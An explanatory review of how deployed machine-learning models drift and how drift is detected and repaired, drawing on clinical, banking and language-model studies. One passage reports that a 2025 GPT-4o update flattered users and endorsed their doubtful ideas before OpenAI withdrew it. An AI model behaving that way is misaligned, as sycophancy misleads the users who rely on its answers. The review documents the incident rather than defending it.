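*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) covers models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals. The models were trained on data up to 2017 or 2018 and tested on patients up to 2021. ROC-AUC did not differ significantly between years, even during the pandemic, but calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, as it did for all of Kopanitsa's systems. The studies disagree more about whether the shift matters. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues weighed the benefit of correct alerts against the harm of false ones and found no loss of usefulness at the thresholds they considered. The team included staff of the software company Dedalus, which gives it an interest in stable models, although its method was reasonable.

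### Models that stayed stable

Several other hospital models have declined little. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study from Hong Kong, trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The 2008 model reached a ROC-AUC of 0.852, less than 0.03 below the 2017 model's 0.878. The 2013 model did best, at 0.881.

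*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* found no drift in a year of use of a tool that guides blood-culture testing, even though 328 of its patients had COVID-19, which was absent from its training data. A system that detects self-harm in emergency-department notes had a recall of 0.79 in its original test and 0.76 over the next four years, according to *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* describes an emergency-admissions model whose performance was stable until the pandemic and then declined by a small but statistically significant amount.

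These results cannot show what percentage of deployed models drift, because no study here took a random sample of the models in use. Journals and newspapers have more reason to report a collapse than stable performance, which inflates the apparent rate of decline. Kopanitsa also excluded systems that their owners retrained often, so that study observed only models left alone. Other kinds of selection lower the apparent rate, since a hospital may drop a failing model before anyone has studied it, and companies have little reason to publish their own failures. The evidence supports the view that many unmaintained models decline slowly and a few collapse, often after an identifiable event such as a change of codes.

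### The age of a language model's training text

Language changes too, and Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, devised a score for how fast a model falls behind. Let S(t′→t) be the performance of a model trained on text from period t′ and tested on text from period t. They compare it with a model trained on the same period as the test:

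D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] · sign(t′ − t)

The sign makes D negative for models trained on text older than the test period and positive for models trained on newer text, if both do worse than the model trained on text from the test period itself. A straight line fitted through these values therefore slopes upwards, and its slope is the temporal degradation score for that test period. Suppose models trained on text from 2015, 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2019 score 70, 74, 80, 75 and 69 on text from 2017. The values of D are −10, −6, 0, 5 and 11, and the slope is 5.3 points per year. Luu and colleagues average this score over all test periods.

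They applied the score to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, after fine-tuning it for eight tasks. The score was 7.72 for guessing a US politician's party from a tweet, 5.46 for guessing which of three news organisations published an article, and 0.26 for predicting the star rating of a Yelp review. These scores are not exactly comparable, because the periods are one year apart for the reviews and two for the news articles. Over five years the party classifier lost as much as 40 points of F1. Label shift may be part of the reason, since Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones two to one in 2015 and the reverse was true by 2020.

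If researchers train a model once and test it on later and later data, a falling score may only mean that the later cases are harder, as *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out. Most of the hospital studies have this weakness, though the Hong Kong one does not. Keeping the test fixed and varying the age of the training data avoids the problem. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) addresses it by comparing a model trained once in January 2012 with one updated every month, and the gap between them widens over time.

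Lazaridou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models predict text less well the longer after their training period it was written, and that larger models did not solve this. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could not fully make up for old pretraining text. Today's models are far more capable, but without search they still cannot report what changed after training ended. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) collected facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, in areas such as finance, sport and US food and drug regulation. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 24 of 103 open questions about them.

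### Whether web search makes up for old knowledge

Search closes most of the gap on current news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested several chatbots over 14 days on multiple-choice questions about US and Canadian news. They got 89% to 97% right with search and 51% to 61% without it. Each question had five options, so guessing alone would score 20%. If a chatbot without search scored 57% and guessed whenever it lacked the answer, it knew the answer to only about 46% of the questions. The chatbots therefore needed search more than the drop in scores suggests. Grok 4, which depended on search the most, made 0.8 errors a day with it and 12.2 without it.

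Open questions are harder. *Look It Up* (2025) tested models on widely reported recent events. None exceeded 72% accuracy even with built-in search, and all scored zero without it. Accuracy was highest when a model searched once and lower when it searched several times, perhaps because models search more often on difficult questions.

A model with web search can also miss evidence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on 6,137 political claims. GPT-4o with web search judged 77% of them correctly, and 92% when it was also given six pieces of curated evidence. The age of a claim made little difference. For a company that relies on a model with search, the quality of the retrieved pages may therefore matter more than the model's training cutoff.

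### When the provider changes the model

These measurements all depend on the model staying the same while the data changes. A company that rents a language model through a query interface cannot assume this, because the provider may retrain the model under the same name, change the hidden instructions sent with each query, or alter the software and hardware that run it. In the formula for expected loss, f would also change with time. A customer can detect this by sending the same set of questions on different dates. Any change in the scores beyond random variation must then come from the provider.

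*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. An earlier draft had reported a fall from 98% to 2%, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that its test used only primes, so a model that merely switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "composite" would give the same result. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The code had not necessarily become worse, but customers whose software ran the answers directly would still have seen more of them fail.

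Providers have since described some of their own failures. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their doubtful ideas, and within days the company began withdrawing it. OpenAI later explained that its automated tests and user trials had looked good, and that it had released the update even though some expert testers felt something was off.

Anthropic reported in September 2025 that three infrastructure faults had lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different version of the service, affecting 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's own evaluations did not catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated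 mistakes. A user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again, while others saw nothing unusual, so a customer who sent a few hundred test questions from one account could easily have missed the problem.

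## Detecting drift when correct answers arrive late

Suppose the bank learned the true label of every payment by the next morning. It could then watch for drift with a control chart, a tool from factory quality control. Say the classifier's normal error rate is 2% and the bank checks 1,000 labelled payments a day. The daily count of errors varies by chance around 20, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 4.4. The chart plots each day's count and raises an alarm if it is more than three standard deviations above normal, which here means more than 33 errors. Without drift, a false alarm occurs on about two days in a thousand. If the error rate rises to 3.4%, the count exceeds 33 on about half of all days, so the alarm usually comes within two days. The bank would chart recall and precision in the same way.

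According to *STUDD* (2021), a paper on detecting drift without labels, most drift detectors track the model's errors and assume that the correct answers are available right after the predictions. In practice the answers often come late, cover only some cases or never come. Leest and colleagues note that a bank may confirm fraud only after an investigation, a customer's report or a later chargeback. If the bank blocks a payment, no loss can occur, so the bank may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent. In the example from *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), a classifier that looks for hate speech in live tweets would need people to read and label messages continuously.

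Lenders wait a long time to learn whether their risk predictions were right. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023), banks usually count a customer as in default after three missed payments in a 12-month cycle. If a bank accepts 100 customers with an average predicted risk of 5%, it has to wait a year to compare the prediction with the outcome. Even then the comparison is weak, because nine or more of those customers would default about 6% of the time even if the model were accurate.

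### Tests on the inputs

The bank knows every payment's inputs immediately, so it can at least check whether their distribution has changed. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one numerical input, such as the amount. For every possible amount, it compares the share of old payments at or below that amount with the share of new ones. The largest gap is the test statistic. If 80% of old payments but only 70% of new ones were for €50 or less, and no other amount gives a larger gap, the statistic is 0.10. The test converts the statistic into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the distribution had not changed.

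With enough cases, the test rejects stability even when the change is trivial. Du Pisanie and colleagues compared a development sample that was 50% male with a later sample of 100,000 customers that was 50.5% male. The p-value was 0.15%, so the change was statistically significant, though few lenders would care about it. Large banks rescore millions of customers a month, so they often have this problem.

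Lenders more often use the population stability index. They sort an input, or the model's own score, into *k* groups. If *q*ⱼ is the share of customers in group *j* when the model was built and *P*ⱼ is the share now, then

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

No term is negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one.

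Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that these cutoffs ignore both the number of customers and the number of groups. With ten equal groups, the index exceeds 0.1 by chance about a third of the time when there are only 100 new customers, but practically never when there are 100,000. The index also becomes infinite if a group is empty in one of the two periods, which would happen as soon as customers started paying with a new phone wallet.

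A larger problem is that the index does not reflect where the model makes its errors. Suppose the payments fall into three groups, with classifier error rates of 2%, 5% and 30%.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Stability index | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate within the group | 2% | 5% | 30% | | |
| Share at release | 50% | 30% | 20% | | 8.5% |
| Share after a small shift | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.063 | 11.3% |
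| Share after a large shift | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.430 | 5.1% |

For the small shift, the index is (−0.1) · ln(0.8) + 0 + 0.1 · ln(1.5) = 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063. This is below the 0.1 alarm threshold, yet the total error has risen by a third because the extra payments are in the group the model handles worst. The large shift gives an index far above 0.25, but the error falls.

A different formula would not solve this. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an index based on effect sizes, which does not depend on sample size and has an alarm threshold of 0.1. It would correctly raise an alarm for the small shift, with a value of 0.15, but it would also raise one for the large, beneficial shift, with a value of 0.48. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* makes the general point that the same shift can harm one model and not another, so a test that ignores the model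 cannot predict whether the shift will do harm. A bank that knows its error rate in each group should use importance weighting to calculate the new total error, as long as the rates within the groups have not changed.

Testing inputs one at a time can also miss a change in how they combine. Suppose foreign payments and night-time payments each still make up a tenth of traffic, but most foreign payments now happen at night. To catch this, the bank can train a second classifier to tell old payments from new ones and test it on held-back payments. If the two periods have the same distribution, the classifier should do no better than chance. If it correctly labels 530 of 1,000 held-back payments, half of them old, the p-value is about 3%.

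A bank that tested 50 inputs separately every day, each at the usual 5% level, would get two or three false alarms a day even if nothing had changed. A stricter level would reduce false alarms, but the bank would then need more payments to detect a real shift. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared two monitoring toolkits, Alibi Detect and NannyML, on aerial images from datasets that had lowered the accuracy of three image classifiers. Detection rates generally rose with the number of images in each window, but the size of the increase varied widely by method, classifier and dataset.

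### Estimates from the model's own confidence

Another approach is to estimate the model's accuracy directly. A classifier's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any answer. If the classifier is well calibrated, its average confidence on a large batch of new cases will be close to its accuracy on that batch, so this estimate needs no labels.

Modern neural networks are usually overconfident, so this estimate tends to be too high. Developers can use old labelled data to correct it with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number before turning the logits into probabilities. For example, dividing logits of 2 for fraud and 0 for genuine by 2 lowers the fraud probability from 0.88 to 0.73.

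Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a simpler correction called average thresholded confidence. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 old cases wrong. The developer finds the confidence level that exactly 100 of the 1,000 cases fall below, say 0.72. If 160 of 1,000 new cases fall below 0.72, the estimated accuracy is 84%. The cases below the threshold need not be the ones the model got wrong, because the method uses only their number. In tests on image and language data, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

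A single correction for all cases works poorly when one class is rare. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, explain that models tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. Their tool, MOVAL, therefore fits a separate correction for each class, which lets it estimate precision and recall as well as accuracy. Suppose the bank's classifier flags 400 payments with an average corrected fraud probability of 0.6, and passes 9,600 with an average of 0.01. We would expect 240 frauds among the flagged payments and 96 among the rest, which gives a precision of 60% and a recall of 71%. Compared with earlier methods, across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, MOVAL cut the error of the estimates by 43% for real-world classification and by more than half for marking regions in images.

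Those tests mostly concern changes in how images were taken, such as a different scanner. Other shifts can break the correction even if the right answer for each input stays the same. Suppose that, among payments the model classifies with 90% confidence, it is right on 95% of domestic ones and 45% of foreign ones. If one in ten of these payments is foreign, the model is right 90% of the time overall, so its confidence looks well calibrated. If foreign payments grow to three in ten, its accuracy drops to 80% while its average confidence stays at 90%. These estimates depend on calibration, which was usually the first property to worsen in the hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed.

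*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes the weakness to these methods' reliance on only the model's own outputs, which a shift may already have biased. The paper proposes adding a second, general-purpose model for guidance.

### Disagreement between models

Models that fit the old data equally well may give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. D3M, a monitor that Nguyen and colleagues designed to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts, uses this effect in three steps.

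1. Train. The developers give the network a last layer that produces a probability distribution over logits instead of one fixed set. They can then draw many slightly different sets of answers from one network. The average over these is the model that goes into use.
2. Calibrate. On a batch of old cases that were not used in training, the developers draw many alternative sets of answers and record the largest share of cases on which any of them differs from the average model. They repeat this for many batches, which shows how much disagreement is normal.
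3. Deploy. The monitor does the same calculation on a batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if the largest disagreement is above, say, the 90th percentile of the old values. That sets the false positive rate at 10% as long as the data have not changed.

The monitor needs neither labels nor the training data once the model is in use, which helps a hospital that may not keep copying patient records. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with other methods on three shifts known to lower accuracy. The table gives the share of harmful shifts each method detected from batches of 50 cases. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring.

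| Method | Heart-disease records | Everyday photographs | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier telling old cases from new | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Detectron | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| D3M | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

D3M was close to the best method on images but less dependable on the heart-disease records, where its detection rate had a standard deviation of 0.33 over ten runs. With batches of ten cases, it detected 38% of the shifts in those records, still more than any other method. The heart-disease dataset is the only one of the three arranged in rows and columns, like the bank's data, so the bank has the most reason for caution.

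D3M's main benefit should be fewer false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, and its performance hardly changed in later half-years. D3M rarely raised an alarm, while the other methods raised more. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more and more older patients, performance fell clearly and every method detected the drop.

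The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, which rules out concept shift. It also requires higher disagreement to mean higher error. The proof of that link works only if disagreement rises by at least 2κ, where κ is the size of the shift, measured as the largest difference between the old and new data in the probability of any set of inputs. But a shift of size κ can raise disagreement by at most κ, so no real shift meets the condition. The theoretical limit on false alarms therefore covers shifts that leave disagreement low, which are not quite the same as harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that if the alternative models disagree more on old data than on new, the detection rate stays near the false positive rate, however many cases the monitor examines. A more accurate original model makes this failure less likely.

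*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models pretrained to make predictions from any table, proposes raising an alarm only if one test detects a shift and another detects likely harm. If nothing has changed, the combined false positive rate cannot exceed the lower of the two separate rates. Once the data have shifted, no fixed limit on that rate is possible, because the old cases used to calibrate the tests no longer resemble the new ones. Even then, adding the harm test can only remove alarms that the shift test would raise alone.

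### What no label-free method can catch

Suppose the fraudsters who switched to small domestic payments imitate genuine ones so well that the mix of inputs stays exactly the same, even though more of these payments are fraudulent. The classifier's scores, its confidence and its disagreement with other models then have the same distribution as before. Any label-free monitor calculates its alarm from the inputs and these quantities, so its chance of raising an alarm is still just its false positive rate.

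*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this in tests across two domains. When only the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, its indirect measures of performance did not change at all in any time window. In practice, a concept shift often changes the inputs slightly too, since fraudsters rarely copy genuine customers perfectly, and a monitor may detect that change.

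Garg and colleagues prove more generally that nobody can determine a classifier's accuracy on new data without an assumption that fixes P(y | x) in that data, even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs. An estimate based on a wrong assumption will also be wrong.

The hospital model described earlier flags 170 of every 1,000 patients, and 80 of those 170 are infected. Suppose its only input is one positive-or-negative test, and it flags every positive. Some months later it flags 114 of every 1,000. If the infection has become rarer (label shift), 16 of the 114 are infected and the precision has fallen from 47% to 14%. If different patients now come to the hospital but a flagged patient is as likely to be infected as before (covariate shift), about 54 of the 114 are infected and the precision is still 47%. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases. Checking 20 flagged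 patients would probably show which shift occurred, because about three should be infected under label shift and about nine under covariate shift.

### Testing continuously without false alarms

Even a monitor with labels can raise too many false alarms if it tests too often. A test with a 5% false positive rate, run daily, has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days. The bank's control chart has a much stricter limit but would probably still raise one within a year.

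Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed a remedy in 2022. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe it as follows. Let R₀ be the model's expected loss before release, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let R̄ₜ be its average expected loss over all time steps up to t. The monitor should raise an alarm if R̄ₜ exceeds R₀ by more than a tolerance ε. Neither loss is known exactly, so the monitor calculates two bounds from labelled cases. U₀ is above R₀ with probability at least 1 − δ₁, and Lₜ is below R̄ₜ at every time step at once with probability at least 1 − δ₂. The alarm rule is

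Lₜ > U₀ + ε

Suppose the model has not become harmfully worse, so that R̄ₜ ≤ R₀ + ε throughout. If both bounds hold, then Lₜ ≤ R̄ₜ ≤ R₀ + ε ≤ U₀ + ε, and the monitor never raises an alarm. A false alarm requires one of the bounds to fail, so the chance of ever getting one is at most δ₁ + δ₂, no matter how long the monitor runs.

This guarantee makes the monitor slower. With 10,000 labelled cases from before release and δ₁ = 5%, U₀ is 1.2 percentage points above the measured loss under a standard formula, which is a lot for a classifier with an error rate of 2%. Averaging over the whole past adds further delay. If the classifier's error rate is 2% for 200 days and then jumps to 6%, a monitor with a tolerance of 2 points cannot properly raise an alarm for another 200 days, because the average does not pass 4% until then. Zhang and colleagues say they are looking for persistent decline, and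 a bank that fears sudden attacks would need to restart the average regularly or combine the monitor with a control chart.

### A few true labels and many machine-made ones

The fewer labels the bank has, the lower Lₜ is and the later the alarm comes. Zhang and colleagues tighten the bound by having a second model label many more cases, then using the few true labels to correct its mistakes. They estimate the loss at each time step as

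R̂ = η · (average loss on unlabelled cases, using machine labels) + (average loss on labelled cases, using true labels) − η · (average loss on labelled cases, using machine labels)

Suppose η is 1 and a company monitors a chatbot. A second language model marks 12% of 1,500 answers as wrong. People check another 100 answers and find 15% wrong, while the second model marks 11% of those answers as wrong. The second model's figure is 4 points too low on the checked answers, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 15 − 11 = 16%.

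The estimate is right on average however bad the machine labels are, because their errors cancel between the first and last terms. It varies less than an estimate from the 100 human checks alone if the second model usually agrees with people. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on machine labels. The monitor can choose η from past data, and η should approach zero if those labels carry no information. Machine labels also widen the estimate's possible range to between −η and 1 + η, which loosens the bounds. They speed up the alarm only if they reduce the noise enough to outweigh the looser bounds.

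In the experiments, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each time step. The first test gave an image classifier gradually noisier pictures. The true loss crossed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method using only true labels raised one at about step 800. A label-free monitor raised no alarm.

Zhang and colleagues then monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from several public tests. They mixed in harder questions from step 200, and the true loss crossed the permitted level at step 280. Other language models' answers to the same questions served as machine labels. With true labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. Adding machine labels from the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B brought it forward to step 509, and adding them from the much stronger GPT-4.1 brought it forward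 to step 450. GPT-4.1 therefore cut the delay after the crossing from about 250 steps to 170, but the monitor still needed a true label at each of those steps.

False alarms stayed below the target rate of 15% in a separate test on the same questions. The main experiments allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, which is high for a hospital that would have to withdraw a model. A stricter limit would have delayed every alarm. The guarantee requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of the same traffic as the unlabelled ones, although Zhang and colleagues call it assumption-free. A company that checked only the answers users complained about would overestimate the loss.

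Unlike label-free monitoring, monitoring with true labels can catch a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because the labels show that their relation to the inputs has changed. Unlabelled cases can also help. In the simulations of *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026), a test that combined a few labels with many unlabelled cases detected this kind of shift significantly more often than the same test using only the labels.

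### Testing the model on old labels

A company can pay people to check a chatbot's answers today, but a lender can't pay anyone to label a loan whose first payment is not yet due. For such outcomes, only old labels are available. Leest and colleagues therefore alter old labelled cases until they resemble current data, then run the model on them.

They first use data pipeline records, such as whether a join succeeded or how old a snapshot was, to find what has broken. They then damage the old data in the same way. If age is missing for 60% of current customers, they remove it from 60% of old ones and fill the gaps as the pipeline would. Next they apply importance weighting to match the old data to the current mix of customers, using only inputs that the faults have not affected. Finally they run the model on the altered cases and compare its answers with the known labels.

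Tests of the method used twelve public datasets from the TableShift benchmark and data about music-streaming subscribers, taxi trips and loans, all with artificial faults. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and true F1, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Estimate | TableShift, missing data | Subscribers, missing data | Subscribers, outdated activity data | Loans, missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
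| Assume nothing has changed | 4.8 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 2.9 |
| Importance weighting only | 4.0 | 9.9 | 17.0 | 3.5 |
| Reproduce faults and weight | 2.6 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 3.4 |

Reproducing both the faults and the change in customers usually gave the best estimate, though assuming that nothing had changed was slightly better for the loan model's F1. Estimates for the subscriber data are still typically off by 7 points, which is too much to reliably detect a 3-point decline.

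The same procedure can estimate how much a repair would help by comparing the altered data with a version that leaves out one fault. In the ninth week of the subscriber example, correcting the units of money would have raised F1 by far the most. The method identified this repair as the best but underestimated the gain. Without weighting for the change in customers, the estimated gain was slightly negative, so an engineer relying on it would have left the most damaging fault in place.

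Leest and colleagues also tested four faults at once, giving the method information about only some of them. Its errors grew as fewer faults were identified, but with even one identified, it estimated current performance better than importance weighting did in every case. The method cannot reproduce a change that leaves no trace in the pipeline's records or in the inputs it uses for weighting, which may be why it missed the sharp drop in the eighth week of the subscriber example. The labels that showed the drop arrived 37 days after the predictions.

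## Repairing a model that has drifted

An alarm does not identify what needs repair. The table lists the main options from least to most intrusive. A more intrusive repair is not always better, because each repair works for only some types of shift.

| Repair | What it cures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the data pipeline | Recording faults | Pipeline records, no new labels |
| Move the decision threshold | Label shift | The new prevalence and old labelled cases |
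| Recalibrate the probabilities | Label shift, and concept shift that leaves the ranking intact | Hundreds to thousands of recent labels |
| Reweight the old data and train again | Covariate shift, if the old data include every kind of case | Old labelled cases and new unlabelled ones |
| Retrain on recent data | All three types of shift | Many recent labels |
| Fall back to an older model or a simple rule | A faulty new version, or an input that has become useless | A stored version or a rule that works on recent cases |
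| Withdraw the model | The harm, but not the shift | People who can do the work instead |

Repair should start with the data pipeline, because any other repair would fit the model to faulty inputs. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, exported one retinal scan in three file formats and ran the same model on each. It outlined the retina correctly in one format, left gaps in the outline in another and missed a membrane in the third. Going back to the original format fixes this without any labels. The operator should still test the repair on old labelled cases, since Leest and colleagues found that refreshing stale data can lower F1.

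### Correcting for a new prevalence

The hospital can repair its infection model, whose precision fell from 47% to 14% when prevalence fell from 10% to 2%, without retraining it. If the hospital flags every patient with at least a 20% probability of infection, it can multiply each patient's predicted odds by 9/49, the factor by which the odds of infection in the population have changed, and keep the 20% threshold. It could instead leave the scores alone and raise the threshold to 0.58, because a score of 0.58 now corresponds to a true probability of 20%. Both repairs flag the same patients. Applying both would be a mistake, because the hospital would then flag only patients with a true probability of at least 58%.

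Under label shift, the hospital can use its old test cases to predict how the new threshold will perform. Suppose half of the infected patients and 2% of the healthy ones in those cases scored above 0.58. Among 1,000 patients today, the model would flag 10 of the 20 infected and about 20 of the 980 healthy. Precision would rise from 14% to 34%, which means about two false alarms for each real case instead of six.

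However, the model now misses half of the infected patients instead of a fifth. Of the 84 patients it no longer flags, 6 (7%) are infected, well below the hospital's 20% standard. If the hospital cannot accept those misses, it can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. Neither repair changes the ranking of patients, so neither can improve recall and precision together.

The hospital can estimate the new prevalence without labels. If p is the prevalence, the old threshold flags a share of 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) of patients. When that share is 11.4%, p is 2%. This estimate is valid only under label shift, so the hospital should check it by testing a small random sample of patients.

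### Recalibrating or refitting

Recalibration generalises this correction. If p is the model's original probability and p′ the corrected one, then

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b · ln(p / (1 − p))

The infection example has a = ln(9/49) = −1.69 and b = 1. An operator who does not know the new prevalence can estimate the intercept, a, from recent labelled cases. The slope, b, corrects predictions that are too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.69, the slope that Kopanitsa's sepsis system eventually reached, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.18. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model for heart complications of Kawasaki disease. The complications affected 2.4% of patients in one cohort and 9.7% in the other, and the developers adjusted only the intercept.

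Refitting re-estimates every weight in the model, so it needs more data. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared the two on a US model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They updated the model every quarter from 2010 to 2015, with about 456 patients and 60 deaths per quarter. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

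| Quarterly update | Brier score, latest quarter's data | ROC-AUC, latest quarter's data | Brier score, last eight quarters' data | ROC-AUC, last eight quarters' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| Intercept only | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.113 | 0.608 |
| Full refit | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.113 | 0.602 |

Refitting 15 parameters on 60 deaths made the ranking worse, and even with two years of data the refitted model only matched recalibration on the Brier score. The abstract recommends frequent updating whatever the method, but refitting on new data alone worked better every two years than every quarter. The study updated the model on one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, although a real hospital would have to wait a year to learn the outcomes.

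Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, found the same order with a score built on a 2015 survey of US school students. Its ROC-AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 up to 2023, but it overestimated risk in three of the four later surveys. With 250 new labels, including only 19 to 27 attempts, refitting lowered the ROC-AUC by about 0.04, and intercept recalibration beat refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 1,000 labels, recalibration met the study's calibration standard in 76% to 88% of repetitions, compared with 22% to 70% for refitting.

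In 2021 the old score was already well calibrated, and updating it mainly added noise. In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, every updating method likewise gave worse calibration than no update when the event rate stayed constant. An operator should therefore confirm that the probabilities are wrong before correcting them.

Both clinical comparisons favour recalibration partly because the old models still ranked people about as well as before. Recalibration would do little for the bank once fraudsters switch to small domestic payments. A higher intercept raises the score of every payment, so the large foreign ones would still rank above the new frauds. The bank would have to re-estimate the weights, which requires recent fraud labels.

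### Choosing the data for retraining

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the operator can retrain the model on old labelled cases with importance weights. Weighting makes the data less informative. In the earlier example of growing foreign traffic, 1,000 weighted payments give about as much information as 690 unweighted ones.

To repair a model after concept shift, the operator needs recent labels and has to decide how much old data to keep. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict failures of disks and computing jobs, and found that training only on recent data used up to 25% less energy than training on all the data. But training only on recent data can leave out seasonal examples that a fraud model needs.

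Keeping all the old data also has a drawback, because old cases dilute the new pattern. In *Performance Estimation Methods for Diagnosing Model Quality Degradation under Covariate Shift*, Víquez Segura (2023) retrained forecasting models twice on a growing history of avocado sales and taxi trips. Errors still tended to rise after each retraining, and some retrained models did worse than the originals.

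### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

Suppose retraining costs €20,000, and each day since the last retraining adds €100 to the bank's daily losses. If the bank retrains every T days, its average daily cost is 20,000/T + 100T/2, which is lowest at T = 20. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) likewise treats the decision as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of mistakes. This calculation suits steady drift. If the data change in rare jumps, retraining on a schedule wastes money between them, and retraining when a reliable alarm detects a change should work better.

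Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, tested this in 3,933 simulated runs with a limited number of retrainings. One alarm went off when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and the other, ADWIN, compared error rates in older and newer stretches of data. The table gives accuracy on artificial data after the change, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
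|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold reacted to noise, and when retraining was fast, it used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none after it. ADWIN used only 30% of its retraining allowance under gradual change. When retraining was scheduled every 500 steps but took 520 to finish, every second retraining was skipped without warning.

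The experimental design favoured scheduled retraining, because the change came halfway through each run and about half of the evenly spaced retrainings therefore happened after it. Labels also arrived immediately. When the model updated itself after every labelled case, no retraining policy was meaningfully better than never retraining, but a bank that waits weeks for chargebacks cannot update that quickly.

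In other studies, updating a model when a detector raised an alarm worked better than updating it on a schedule. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found that retraining after an alarm used up to 40% less energy than retraining on a schedule if the detector was reliable. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* that a model predicting deaths in seven Toronto hospitals performed better when a label-free detector triggered its updates than when it was updated at fixed intervals. The reported gain of 0.44 in ROC-AUC over an unchanged model is implausibly large, so only the direction is informative. According to *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, a kidney-injury model updated after alarms stayed better calibrated over six years than one retrained yearly, and it needed one retraining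 and two recalibrations.

A false alarm does little harm if the response is a simple recalibration. But if each alarm uses up one of a limited number of retrainings, retraining on a schedule is the safer default. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) proposes a policy that uses drift signals, performance and cost to learn when to retrain. When labels arrived late, the policy outperformed a schedule that retrained equally often.

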